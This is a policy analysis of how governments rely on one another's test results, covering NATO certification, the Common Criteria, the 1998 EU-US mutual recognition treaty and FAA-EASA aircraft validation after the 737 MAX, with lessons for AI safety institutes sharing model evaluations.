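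Recognition can also end. The European Defence Agency's *EMAD R* (2023) has a section on suspending or withdrawing it, and the UK Military Aviation Authority's *MMAR Issue 3* covers how long recognition lasts and how to renew it. These provisions matter because an authority can lose experienced staff or change its methods after its partners have examined it.

What one authority accepts here is the competence of another to do a particular kind of work. Suppose Spain has recognised Italy's authority for aircraft certification, and both countries buy the same helicopter. Spain could use Italy's findings on the rotor and spend its own time on the different radio that it wants to fit. Spain would still decide whether its own helicopters may fly. (Civil regulators also rely on one another's certification of aircraft, under separate agreements.)

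The countries in the forum have not moved quickly. More than sixteen years after they adopted their plan, the agency was still revising a procedure for national authorities to recognise one another. The countries would have had much less need for this procedure if a joint organisation had taken over the work.

### NATO's work on certifying military AI

The AI strategy NATO adopted in 2021 has six principles of responsible use, including reliability, lawfulness and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO said the safety and security of an AI application would be subject to testing throughout its life, including through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". Each ally could therefore test the same system under its own procedure.

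In October 2022 the allies made a new Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board responsible for putting the principles into practice. NATO describes the board as a forum for its members and the focal point for governing responsible AI. On 7 February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard for AI and data projects, which it planned to finish by the end of the year. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), the standard would include quality controls and help companies and institutions ensure that new projects complied with international law and NATO's values.

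The board was still working on the standard in late November 2023. David van Weel, the NATO official responsible for emerging security challenges, told journalists that he expected it by the end of the year, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023). He said it was meant to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances". It is unclear whether the board finished the standard or whether any member has used it, so the standard cannot count as a success or a failure.

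Ten months was a short time for the task. The manual for rifle ammunition can state how many rounds to fire and how many may fail. It is much harder to set a pass mark for lawfulness and good governance, which depend on who uses an AI system and for what. Even with a finished standard, allies would still have had to decide whether to accept one another's certificates.

Allies that want to rely on one another's checks of military AI can start with STANAG 4107, which covers contracts in all areas of defence products. The guide to choosing the right AQAP includes the question of whether the supplier will have to develop software. If Norway ordered target-recognition software from a French company, it could ask France to check that the company tested each version as the contract required, kept proper records and corrected its mistakes. The French inspector would not normally measure how often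 the software mistook a tractor for a tank, but Norway could write such a test into the contract and ask the inspector to attend.

Sharing the results more widely would be harder. European Security & Defence reports that countries may be reluctant to give allies data on how lethal their ammunition is. A full record of a target-recognition test would be at least as sensitive, because an enemy could learn from it the conditions in which the software fails. Two countries that buy the same software still have good reason to pool their results, since each could test it in terrain and weather that the other had not covered. But each would also need some tests of its own, because Greece could not judge from a test in a Norwegian winter how the software performs in summer heat.

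### What AI safety institutes could copy

The European aviation procedure would probably be the easiest to copy, because one institute can examine how another works without access to any company's AI model. Canada's institute could send Britain's a set of questions about its cyber evaluations alone, such as who sets up the tools, how staff deal with failed runs and who may change a report before the government sees it. If the answers and evidence were good, Canada could recognise Britain's cyber tests for two years without having to judge its tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

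The examinations would mainly take up the time of experts who are already in short supply. If each of the Network's ten members examined the other nine, they would carry out 90 examinations. A joint team could examine each member once, for a total of ten, and each government could then decide whether the team's reports were good enough. Small institutes would benefit most, though they would find it hardest to spare people for the team.

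A country with a specific worry would benefit from asking another government to inspect. In the hypothetical case, country B could ask country A's institute whether a new model can attack the old software in B's hospitals, and let A choose the tasks. A would report what it did and found, and B would decide whether to keep the model out of its hospitals. B would get its answer without needing access to the model. But it would have to tell A something about its weakness, and it might refuse to do so for its most secret systems.

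The purchase contract gives NATO's inspectors the right to enter the factory and see its records, whereas AI safety institutes usually depend on the developer's goodwill for access. Governments buy AI too, and could put a similar right into their contracts. This would cover the systems that a ministry or hospital bought, but a developer could still release a model to the public without agreeing to any inspection.

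The burden would also be uneven, because American and British institutes have the best access to leading developers and would therefore receive most of the requests. NATO accepts some imbalance of this kind, since Britain and the United States pay for the two ammunition centres that everyone uses. It is doubtful that the two countries would do the same for AI if the requests slowed down their institutes' own work.

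The ammunition system would be the hardest to transfer. One full qualification and a yearly sample would not be enough for a model that changes several times a year, and any certificate would have to name the exact version. The rule on failed production tests could still be useful. If a retest showed that an institute had missed a dangerous ability, its partners would stop relying on the certificates it had issued since its last sound test until someone had checked them.

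Institutes would also need a common reference for checking their laboratories. NATO makes reference batches of ammunition for this purpose. The nearest equivalent would be an openly available model that nobody changes, which each institute would test before testing a new model. An institute whose score was far from the others' would have to find out why before continuing. This would catch a broken tool or a marking error, but it would not show whether the staff were good at drawing out an unfamiliar model's abilities.

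A pass also means more for a cartridge than for an AI model. A round that fires properly from six weapons at three temperatures has done what an army needs it to do, but no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Institutes would therefore do well to make their certificates as limited in meaning as the NATO inspector's signature. They could certify only that they had run the agreed tests on a named version of the model and reported the results in full. Each government would then decide whether that was enough.

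## Civilian agreements to accept foreign test results

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), governments accept certain security certificates from one another, so a company that sells firewalls to ten governments needs one security evaluation instead of ten. An AI developer could similarly face evaluations by ten institutes. The CCRA is the closest technical precedent for AI safety institutes because its laboratories also try to make complicated software fail and cannot prove that it never will.

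In 1998, the European Union and the United States signed a broader agreement to accept each other's tests and inspections in six industries. The treaty worked in some industries and failed in others. Because the two sides and the general rules were the same throughout, comparing the industries makes it easier to see why.

### What a security certificate covers

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A government agency or another buyer can write a protection profile, which lists the security requirements for a type of product. A profile for firewalls might require them to record every failed login. The manufacturer then describes its product in more detail and may state that it meets the profile.

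An evaluation assurance level, from 1 to 7, shows how thoroughly evaluators checked the manufacturer's claims. At level 2, evaluators study design documents, repeat some of the manufacturer's tests and try fairly simple attacks. At level 4, they also examine source code and look more closely at how the manufacturer controls its development work. According to Common Criteria India, the Indian certification scheme, a higher level means more extensive checking but not necessarily better security.

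AI safety institutes could use a similar scale to show how hard they tried to draw out a model's abilities. Level 1 could mean default settings and one attempt at each task, while level 4 could mean weeks of work by specialists with their own tools. Country B could then insist on level 4 before believing a low score from country A.

The manufacturer pays a laboratory, often a private company, to do the evaluation. An accreditation body first checks the laboratory's staff, equipment and records against a general international standard for testing laboratories, and may ask for results from proficiency tests. The national certification body then licenses the laboratory for Common Criteria work, oversees each evaluation and issues the certificate. This oversight matters because the laboratory has a commercial reason to please the manufacturer.

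Swissbit's Cloud SMAERS 1.0.5 has been through this process. It is part of the security equipment that German law requires in electronic tills to stop shopkeepers from secretly altering their sales records. According to sec-certs, a database of security certificates, Swissbit followed a German protection profile dated July 2020. A licensed laboratory evaluated the product, and the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, certified it in 2024. The certificate is for level 2, with two additions from level 3 on how Swissbit organises development and tracks its source code.

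Suppose a Canadian ministry wants to use the product in its canteens. Canada belongs to the CCRA, so it accepts the level 2 part of the German certificate without another evaluation, but it doesn't have to accept the two additions. The ministry can also decide that a product designed for German tills is of no use in its canteens, however secure the product is.

The certificate applies only to version 1.0.5. If Swissbit makes a small change, it can send the BSI an analysis of the effects, and the BSI can extend the certificate without a full evaluation. After a large change, the laboratory has to evaluate the product again. AI safety institutes would find it harder to tell small changes from large ones, because a little extra training can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend.

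### Members that issue certificates and members that only accept them

The CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000) brought together agencies from Australia, Canada, France, Germany and several other countries. It had 31 members by June 2026, according to *Common Criteria in 2026* (2026), an article by the testing company QIMA. Common Criteria India's *International Partners* divides them into members that issue certificates and members that only recognise them. Cyprus's Digital Security Authority announced that Cyprus had joined the second group in July 2025.

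A country can therefore benefit from the arrangement before it has its own laboratories. The Network could offer the same choice to Kenya, whose institute has not run any of the joint tests on record. Kenya would get usable results without having to claim that it could check them all. But it would depend on the other members to notice when an institute's testing was poor, so it would need some assurance that they were checking.

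The CCRA provides this assurance through peer assessment. A country that wants to issue certificates must first carry out a trial evaluation while experts from other members check whether the laboratory and the certification body do their work properly. Experts are then supposed to return at least every five years to review the records of finished evaluations and talk to the staff, but they do not normally repeat the tests.

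Peer assessment can reveal that a certification body approves reports without reading them, but it is less likely to reveal that a laboratory missed a flaw in a particular firewall. Assessors might also be lenient because the country they are examining may later examine theirs.

Members can refuse a foreign certificate when accepting it would conflict with their own law, in particular when the product will protect classified information. AI safety institutes could make a similar exception. Country B could accept Country A's cyber evaluation for models that its schools and hospitals use, but run its own tests on any model that its defence ministry wants to connect to a classified network.

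### Why recognition shrank in 2014

Until 2014, the CCRA covered certificates from other countries only up to level 4. A writer on GovLoop, a website for public officials, therefore advised buyers who saw a higher level to ask whether the evaluation had taken place in their own country.

Two laboratories could both work at level 4 and do quite different things, because the general method told evaluators how deeply to look but left them to judge what mattered in a firewall or a printer. On 17 September 2012 the CCRA Management Committee met in Paris and agreed on a different approach, which it set out in its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012). Governments, manufacturers and laboratories would together write a "collaborative" protection profile for each type of product, with matching tests. All members agreed that this would help make results repeatable and comparable.

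Two countries objected to the plan to recognise other products' certificates only up to level 2, but the limit went into the new arrangement. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, the agreement ratified on 8 September 2014 covers certificates that strictly follow a collaborative profile. For other certificates, it covers only the checks that belong to level 2 or below and those on how a manufacturer fixes flaws. Members continued to recognise older certificates.

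The committee argued that the new profiles would be useful for government purchasing in several countries and would be "tools for fair competition", since manufacturers and laboratories could influence them. The testing laboratory atsec (2012) replied on its blog that profiles were unlikely to cover every product that governments needed evaluated, and that a manufacturer might fail to match a profile because it had invented something new. Atsec had a commercial interest in the outcome because it earns money from evaluations, but its prediction was right in at least one case. Swissbit's product had no collaborative profile in 2024, so Canada need not accept the two additions.

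Where a joint profile did exist, members could agree on it quite quickly. The revision history in the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2020) shows a first public draft in September 2014 and a version for use in February 2015. The next full version came more than two years later. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025), expert groups were still working on profiles in late 2025, seeking comments on new ones for disk encryption in November and publishing another updated profile in December.

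The Network will probably face the same choice. Its members could accept one another's results on almost any model if they agreed to rely only on simple checks. To rely on deeper tests, they would first have to specify in detail how to test for one kind of danger, and they would have no common method for dangers that nobody had thought of yet.

### The European group that kept deeper recognition

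Some European countries began recognising one another's security certificates before the CCRA's 2000 agreement. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* dates their first agreement to March 1998 and lists eleven signatories, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. The group, known as SOG-IS, continued to recognise certificates up to level 4 for all products after the CCRA cut its general limit to level 2. France would therefore accept Swissbit's two additions as well as the level 2 part.

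SOG-IS members accept certificates above level 4 only in a few technical domains, such as smart cards. The agreement's third version, SOG-IS (2010), lists the domains in one annex and the certification bodies that comply with its rules in another. A body must show competence in a domain before the other members accept its high-level certificates there. A body could therefore be qualified to certify ordinary software but not bank cards.

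Smart cards suit this arrangement because much of the industry is European and the products are fairly alike. Manufacturers, laboratories and certification bodies meet to share new attacks and agree on how difficult each one is, so a laboratory in France and one in Germany are likely to try similar attacks. The Network could set up a group like this for cyber evaluations, starting with the three or four institutes that do the most work on them, and let others join once they have shown they can keep up.

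The European Union has since replaced this voluntary system for its own members with a legal one, its Common Criteria scheme (EUCC), which began to apply in February 2025. EU law makes a certificate from one member state valid in all of them, so a government can no longer choose whether to join. The EUCC keeps peer assessment for bodies that issue certificates at the higher of its two levels. Britain, one of the eleven original signatories, is outside the EUCC because it has left the EU.

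European recognition became general only when EU law required it, which supporters of a central authority could cite in their favor. But the voluntary group had already been working for more than 25 years, and the EU could build on its methods and experienced staff. Imposing recognition on countries whose laboratories had never worked together would have been much harder.

### One treaty with very different results

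The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition Between the European Community and the United States* (1998) had a framework of general rules and six annexes for particular industries. The two sides signed it in London on 18 May 1998, and it took effect that December. Each side kept its own standards, but a German laboratory could test a telephone against American rules, and the American regulator would accept the result without retesting it.

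Large companies on both sides of the Atlantic had pressed for the treaty. According to MD+DI, a medical device trade magazine, the US Trade Representative's office predicted during the negotiations that it would save up to 10 per cent of the cost of delivering American exports to Europe. The table shows what became of five of the six annexes, omitting the one on recreational boats.

| Industry | American regulator | Time set for building confidence | What happened |
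|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 24 months | Still in use |
| Electromagnetic interference | FCC | 24 months | Still in use |
| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | No separate period | EU suspended its obligations in 2003 |
| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Review after three years | Still building confidence in December 2002 |
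| Inspections of drug factories | FDA | Three years | Recognition began in 2017 under a new annex and covered the whole EU by 2019 |

### Why telecoms worked and electrical safety did not

Telecoms companies wanted the agreement because it let them sell new equipment abroad sooner, and the FCC was willing to give up some of its own work. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, note that only the FCC could certify new equipment until 1998, when it began to let private laboratories do so. After that, trusting private laboratories abroad was a smaller step. NIST still acts as the American authority for the two annexes on telecoms and interference.

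European officials also had doubts, because the United States had no coordinated system for approving its many laboratories. They wanted a government to answer for the laboratories' quality. NIST set up a programme to oversee the laboratories, based partly on the European model. Even when private laboratories do the testing, a foreign regulator may want a government to vouch for them.

OSHA, which protects American workers, was much less willing. It requires employers to use certain electrical products only if a laboratory that it recognises has tested them. Under the treaty, European laboratories could gain the same recognition, and OSHA was to rely on European authorities to inspect them. OSHA would then have approved laboratories that its own staff had not visited. If one of them had passed a faulty machine and an American worker had died, Congress would have held OSHA responsible rather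 than the European authority that inspected the laboratory.

American industry gave OSHA little reason to take that risk. Nicolaidis and Shaffer found that nobody in the United States was pressing for the electrical annex. American manufacturers could already sell such products in Europe without an outside test, and they knew how to satisfy OSHA. The laboratories OSHA recognised would have faced new competitors. The main American electrical manufacturers' association at first opposed the annex.

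Negotiators had tried to prevent this by linking the annexes. The two FCC annexes were to come into full operation only when a representative number of laboratories had gained acceptance under the electrical annex. The link gave telecoms companies a reason to press OSHA, but it also meant that an unrelated regulator could put a successful agreement at risk. The telecoms annex survived the failure of the electrical one.

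The European Commission's (2003) proposal to suspend the electrical annex listed the steps OSHA was supposed to follow, including relying on European inspections. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) then suspended the EU's side of the annex. The EU could do this without leaving the rest of the treaty.

The Commission later asked OSHA to let manufacturers themselves declare certain electrical products safe, as they can in the EU, and complained that the American system was a barrier to trade. OSHA requested public comments in 2008. It refused in December 2010, and its head, David Michaels, defended the existing system as reliable and cost-effective, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system*. The European industry association Orgalim (2023) was still asking for an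 agreement under which OSHA would recognise European laboratories, this time for machinery and its electrical equipment.

### Medical devices and drug factories

The FDA had even more to lose from a mistake. Under the medical devices annex, it would have used European reports on manufacturers' quality systems and on certain products (FDA, 1998). Many of those reports would have come from private European companies. TACD, a coalition of consumer groups, objected that the annex moved a public regulator's duties to private bodies in another country. It also argued that such agreements could tie the two sides' rules together and make them harder to improve.

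The annex never made much progress. Clinica's *EU/US devices trade agreement not yet awhile* reported that the two sides had not finished listing the bodies that would do the assessments, although many people had expected the annex to be fully operating by then. FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002) still described confidence-building activities four years after the treaty took effect.

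The annex on drug factories had simpler requirements. Government inspectors would check that a factory followed good manufacturing practice, for example by keeping its equipment clean and its batches consistent, and the importing country would normally accept their report. The importing country could ask questions if the report was inconsistent or if patients were at risk, and send its own inspectors if the answers were unsatisfactory. Each side's own regulator would still decide whether to approve the drug.

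The United States and the EU first had three years to establish that their inspection systems were equivalent, though not necessarily identical. The FDA had to judge the authorities of the EU's member states one by one. The two sides planned to exchange reports, train together and carry out joint inspections, all of which needed experienced staff. The three years ended in 2001 without general recognition.

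The FDA's position changed as more medicines came from abroad. Imports of the products it regulates had already grown from 500,000 shipments in 1970 to 3.7 million in 1996, according to figures that Nicolaidis and Shaffer quote. Sending an inspector to a well-run factory in Sweden left one fewer for less familiar factories in Asia. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to recognise foreign inspections. American officials then observed audits of European inspectorates, which gave them evidence of how each one worked.

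Under the new annex of 2017, each side assessed whether the other's authorities could carry out inspections that met its own requirements. The FDA accepted eight countries that November and added others as it finished assessing them, ending with Slovakia, the last of the 28, in July 2019. The process took more than 17 years longer than the first plan allowed, but the FDA could rely on the countries it had accepted without waiting for the rest. It could also still inspect a European factory if it had reason to.

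AI safety institutes could likewise start accepting test results from partners they have examined, without waiting for the rest of the Network. They would also do better to check whether a partner can run a sound cyber test than whether its country's whole system is equivalent to their own, which would mean comparing laws, budgets and attitudes to risk.

### Conditions for relying on a partner

Nicolaidis and Shaffer distinguish trust between individual officials from confidence in a foreign system. Trust can grow from a few good meetings but may disappear when someone changes jobs. Confidence depends on knowing how the other body works and continuing to check it. The agreements that lasted had ways to do this, such as the CCRA's visiting experts or the FDA's assessments of national inspectorates. Seminars and document exchanges were not enough for medical devices.

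Governments can also make up for weakness in one safeguard by strengthening another. If they know little about a partner, they can accept its results for only a few products, or accept its data and keep the final approval. They can extend the agreement after it has worked for a while. In 2014, the CCRA's members instead narrowed what they accepted automatically while they worked on common tests. This made the arrangement less useful to some manufacturers but gave members less reason to leave.

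In a 2004 paper that Nicolaidis and Shaffer discuss, the European Commission concluded that agreements to test against each other's different rules had proved unworkable, and that common or equivalent standards were a better basis. Telecoms is an exception, but laboratories everywhere must spend time and money learning a second set of rules. For AI, this favours agreeing on a test method before asking institutes to accept each other's results, because sharing the work would save very little if each institute had to test a model by ten countries' methods.

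A treaty does little if the people who must apply it do not want it. Trade officials led the negotiation of the general rules, but OSHA and the FDA had to carry out their annexes, and Nicolaidis and Shaffer found that the agencies obstructed the work where they thought it threatened their duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Transatlantic Regulatory Cooperation* likewise identifies regulators' domestic focus as a key obstacle, and mentions support from political leaders and more involvement by legislators as possible remedies. The FDA's experience suggests that a change in the law helps most when the regulator is also overworked.

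Most AI safety institutes can accept foreign test results more easily than OSHA can, because they do not license models and would not be legally responsible for approving a dangerous one. They are also short of staff, so they have a reason to share the work. Accepting foreign results could become harder if governments give institutes the power to block a release. An institute that had to approve models itself would probably become as cautious as the FDA, so it would be wise for institutes to agree on ways of checking one another before then.

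Public reporting would help show whether an agreement is working. In a study of the FDA's cooperation with the EU, Lutter and Zorn found plenty of information about the FDA's agreements but nothing meaningful about its progress in carrying them out. They recommended regular disclosure, with goals and numerical measures of progress. For AI safety institutes, a simple measure would be how often each institute uses a partner's result instead of running its own test.

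The 1998 treaty also let governments challenge a laboratory's competence. The challenging government had to give its reasons in writing, and the laboratory could reply. If the joint committees could not agree within about 20 days, the challenging government could have the laboratory suspended. The laboratory's earlier results normally remained valid, unless a regulator rejected them on grounds such as health or safety. Regulators could also take a dangerous product off the market immediately, and then had 15 days to explain why.

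These rules let a country stop relying on one laboratory without ending the whole agreement. They also meant that the United States did not have to accept results from a third country's laboratories just because the EU recognised them. The Network would need a similar rule, since Canada might trust Britain's institute without trusting every institute that Britain trusts.

Suspending a partner is less useful if the product can no longer be withdrawn. Nicolaidis and Shaffer give the example of satellite television, where a government that regrets accepting a foreign regulator's decisions can hardly stop its citizens from watching. The same is true of an AI model released for anyone to download. If country B discovers after the release that A's institute missed a dangerous ability, it can reject A's next report but cannot recall the copies. So B has good reason to ask for more evidence before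 accepting a test of a downloadable model than before accepting a test of one the developer can still switch off.

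## Aircraft certification before and after the Boeing 737 MAX

Before an airliner can carry passengers, a regulator must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that sells worldwide needs certificates from many regulators, and repeating every test for each would take years. Civil regulators have therefore relied on one another's work for decades. Their experience helps test two claims about AI safety institutes: that a voluntary network eventually needs legal authority, and that trust between regulators can survive a serious failure.

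### Europe's voluntary network

Before 1970, an aircraft built in one European country could face separate certification tests in each of the others. That year, national regulators formed the body later called the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) to write common rules. By 1999 it had 19 full members and ten more countries were waiting to join, according to Learmount in Flight International. The JAA had no legal authority, so a common rule became law in a country only when that country's regulator put it into effect.

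In 1990 the JAA's members promised to adopt all the common rules, in arrangements that Pardatscher describes as not legally binding. A team of experts from several countries examined each new aircraft, and the members routinely recognised the team's approval. Schout (2011), in *Framework for assessing the added value of an EU agency*, notes that the JAA certified the Airbus A320, A330 and A340. A national body that repeatedly failed to meet the standards could lose the others' recognition.

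Members adopted the rules unevenly. Klaus Koplin, the JAA's secretary general, told Learmount that many states were still struggling to translate them and write them into national law without changing their meaning. EASA, the agency that replaced the JAA, says countries interpreted the common standards differently, which made regulation less efficient and raised the industry's costs. Rules for aircraft design advanced faster than rules for crews, because limits on flying hours affect what airlines must pay their staff.

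From 1991 the EU made some of the common rules legally binding, which created a second delay. The European Commission complained in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)595* (2000) that every general rule the JAA had agreed also had to go through the EU's procedure, and that some parties used the second round to reopen settled questions. Officials told Schout that the JAA, a voluntary network, could be working on the twelfth version of its requirements while EU law still contained the third.

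The Commission and much of the industry wanted a single agency. In July 1998 EU governments authorised talks on creating one by treaty. No JAA state had ever opposed the idea, FlightGlobal reported, but politicians and civil servants balked when a draft specified the powers they would have to give up. Some countries would have needed to change their constitutions. The governments abandoned the treaty, and in 2002 the EU created the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, now the European Union Aviation Safety Agency) under its existing law. EASA began work in September 2003, and the JAA closed in June 2009.

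### What EASA could do that the network could not

EASA could issue a type certificate valid throughout the EU. *Regional aviation safety organisations* (Ratajczyk, 2014) explains that the JAA could only recommend common rules and could not issue certificates on its members' behalf. EASA could also inspect national regulators and report a country that broke the rules to the Commission, which could take legal action. National regulators still certified individual aircraft and licensed pilots, but EU law required the other member states to recognise their decisions.

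Legal authority did not ensure that states applied EASA's rules consistently. In a 2006 Flight Safety Foundation article, the head of a European airline association complained that EASA had no power to insist on a consistent interpretation or to punish a state that ignored its rules. It could report the state to the Commission, but he called that process "time consuming and cumbersome". EASA was also short of staff and hired national regulators to do part of its work.

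Schout thinks most criticism of the JAA was unjustified. Its experts wrote thousands of standards, each new measure drew only about 10 to 20 complaints, and EASA took over the design rules more or less word for word. He relied partly on interviews with people who had worked with the JAA and had reason to remember it kindly, but EASA would hardly have kept bad rules. Koplin's verdict in 1999 was more modest: "This is the maximum that a system like this can achieve."

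The JAA's history therefore supports only part of the claim about legal authority. As a voluntary network, the JAA wrote good common rules and examined aircraft jointly for three decades, but it could not issue a certificate valid everywhere or make every country adopt a new rule on the same day. AI safety institutes that want only comparable results could get them without a central agency. If their governments wanted a single approval for the whole Network, they would need something like EASA. Europe tried and failed to do this by treaty, without relying on the EU's legislature and court, and the Network's governments have no equivalent of those institutions.

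EASA's design also shows how to give a regulator legal powers without fixing its methods in law. EU legislators set the essential safety requirements, and EASA writes the detailed technical specifications, which are not formally binding and can change without new legislation. An AI law could similarly require an institute to test for dangerous cyber abilities but let it choose the test tasks.

### How the United States and Europe divide the work

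The United States and the EU built confidence in each other before they agreed to rely on each other's approvals. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) audited EASA in January 2005 and returned in February 2006. According to the European Commission (2007), the Americans also asked for "shadow certification projects", in which the FAA would follow EASA's work on real aircraft. The agreement took effect in May 2011.

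The regulator in the country where an aircraft is designed certifies it first. The other regulator then validates that certificate, relying as far as possible on the first regulator's tests and doing more extra review when the design is riskier or less familiar. The table draws on the FAA's *Annex 1 Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* and on the FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*.

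| Route | Typical case | What the second regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design change | Nothing; the manufacturer does not even apply |
| Streamlined validation | New propeller with no unusual features | Issues its own certificate within 20 working days, after at most eight hours' work |
| Technical validation | New airliner | Reviews selected areas, doing at most 25 per cent of what a full certification would take |

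If EASA needed 1,000 actions to certify an airliner itself, it could take no more than 250 actions to validate an American one. It may review new technology, exemptions from the usual rules, and subjects on a public list of "safety emphasis items". It must justify any request to review a test report with an accepted reason, such as an accident involving a similar design. The FAA checks the remaining areas against Europe's rules on EASA's behalf.

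Each side keeps some protection against the other's mistakes. It can audit a sample of the other's simpler approvals afterwards. The FAA's *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community* lets either side act immediately on a safety problem, as long as it informs the other within 15 days. If talks fail to settle a disagreement, either side can give 30 days' notice that it will suspend acceptance of the disputed kind of approval. Certificates issued before the suspension stay valid.

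AI safety institutes could use a similar scale. Country B might accept country A's tests of a familiar model without question, but run a quarter of the tests itself when a developer gave the model a new ability to control other software. Country B would have to publish in advance what it always checks, so that developers could prepare and it could not invent an objection to protect a local company.

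### What the 737 MAX accidents revealed

In 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which included a new automatic system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS took its readings from a single sensor. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control, according to Wings Magazine. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

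China grounded the MAX on 11 March and EASA followed on 12 March. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, waited until 13 March. Passengers in Europe were safer because their regulator did not have to wait for the FAA, though the delay does not prove that concern for Boeing held the FAA back.

The FAA then asked experts from nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU, to join its own staff and NASA's in a Joint Authorities Technical Review. They submitted their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that October. It found that the FAA had put too few specialists on the new design and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). It also found that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function, Reuters reported.

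The review also criticised delegated certification, in which the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do part of the checking on its behalf. It found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of these employees. The US-EU agreement gives such employees' findings the same validity as the FAA's own. EASA was therefore relying on the FAA, which was relying on people whose employer wanted the aircraft approved. Closer European review of only the same documents might not have helped, because they did not describe the whole system.

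The same thing could happen with an AI model. If A's institute lets the developer run 30 of the 50 break-in tasks, and B accepts A's score, B is mostly trusting the developer. A should report who ran each test and whether anyone from the institute watched.

### Europe's separate review

EASA would not let the MAX fly again based only on the FAA's approval. It set four conditions: investigators had to understand the two accidents well enough, EASA had to approve Boeing's changes and make them mandatory, EASA had to complete its own independent review of the design, and crews had to be adequately trained. About 20 EASA experts worked on the case for about 20 months (EASA, 2020).

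EASA did its own flight tests and simulator sessions. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) quotes its director, Patrick Ky, as saying it "did not rely on others to do this for us". The review went beyond MCAS. Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* reports that Boeing agreed to address seven further items, and that EASA was concerned about the aircraft's outdated system for alerting the crew to faults. EASA cleared the MAX on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA.

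### How validation has changed since

Ky told the European Parliament that month that the 2011 agreement had led EASA to do less and less work on aircraft the FAA had approved. He said EASA had stopped this trend. *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears*, from Air Freight News, reported that the change would also cover Canadian and Brazilian aircraft. Two Republican members of Congress wrote to the US transportation secretary about Ky's remarks. The FAA's head assured them that he was working with EASA to keep EASA's reviews consistent with the agreement, according to AIN (2021).

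The agreement stayed in force, and the two regulators have kept revising it. The current procedures date from November 2023 and were amended in June 2025. They still aim to reduce the second regulator's involvement, and the annex still has the limit of 25 per cent, so EASA has to achieve closer scrutiny mainly by choosing better what to examine. On 15 December 2025 EASA (2025) revised its list of safety emphasis items for large American aircraft. It added a newer type of computer processor and system safety requirements, the broad area in which the review of MCAS had failed. It also removed two items on off-the-shelf electronics.

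Another Boeing failure tested the relationship between the FAA and EASA on 5 January 2024, when a door panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. In March EASA threatened to suspend its indirect approval of Boeing's production, which relies on the FAA's inspections. Aviación al Día's *EASA to allow FAA to observe its plane audits* (2024) reported that by June EASA was proposing that the FAA observe European audits and that EASA observe the FAA's audits of Boeing. In a later interview with Hepher and Plucinska, EASA's new director, Florian Guillermet, said relations had improved and that the two agencies were "working now as trustful partners".

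The FAA and EASA agreed to leave more lower-risk projects to whichever of them certifies first, so that both could concentrate on new and riskier designs.

This is good evidence that recognition can survive a serious failure. Each regulator could ground an aircraft, repeat some of the work or demand more information without ending the agreement. If the only choices had been to accept everything or nothing, EASA might have kept trusting the FAA for too long or stopped accepting thousands of harmless parts and repairs. But the adjustment came only after 346 people had died. EASA already had the right to examine new technology more closely before the accidents, but the trend under the agreement was towards less scrutiny.

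The MAX crashes also made other regulators more cautious. Canada had practically rubber-stamped the FAA's approval of the plane, according to John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University. Afterward, he said, Canada wanted to go through American designs "like a fine-tooth comb".

### When certification became part of a trade dispute

Canada's caution led to a dispute over four business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. The FAA had certified the G500 in 2018, the G600 in 2019, the G700 in 2024 and the G800 in 2025. Gradek explains in The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that the FAA exempted Gulfstream from its rule on ice in the fuel so that the jets could be certified first and the company could deal with icing later. Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, did not want to do the same because it was concerned that fuel could freeze in extreme cold.

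This was a reasonable question for a second regulator to ask. An exemption can justify extra review under the US-EU procedures, and Canada has more experience than most countries with flying in the cold.

In January 2026 President Trump announced that he would "decertify" all Canadian-made aircraft and put a 50 per cent tariff on those sold in the United States. ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft* points out that he had no direct legal mandate to decertify them. Transport Canada approved all four Gulfstream models the following month. Gradek thinks the threat changed Transport Canada's position, but the transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied that American pressure had influenced the approval.

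The timing supports Gradek, although Transport Canada may have been close to a decision anyway. If pressure did decide the matter, the Canadian certificates are weaker evidence, because foreign regulators can no longer assume that Canada's experts were satisfied about the icing.

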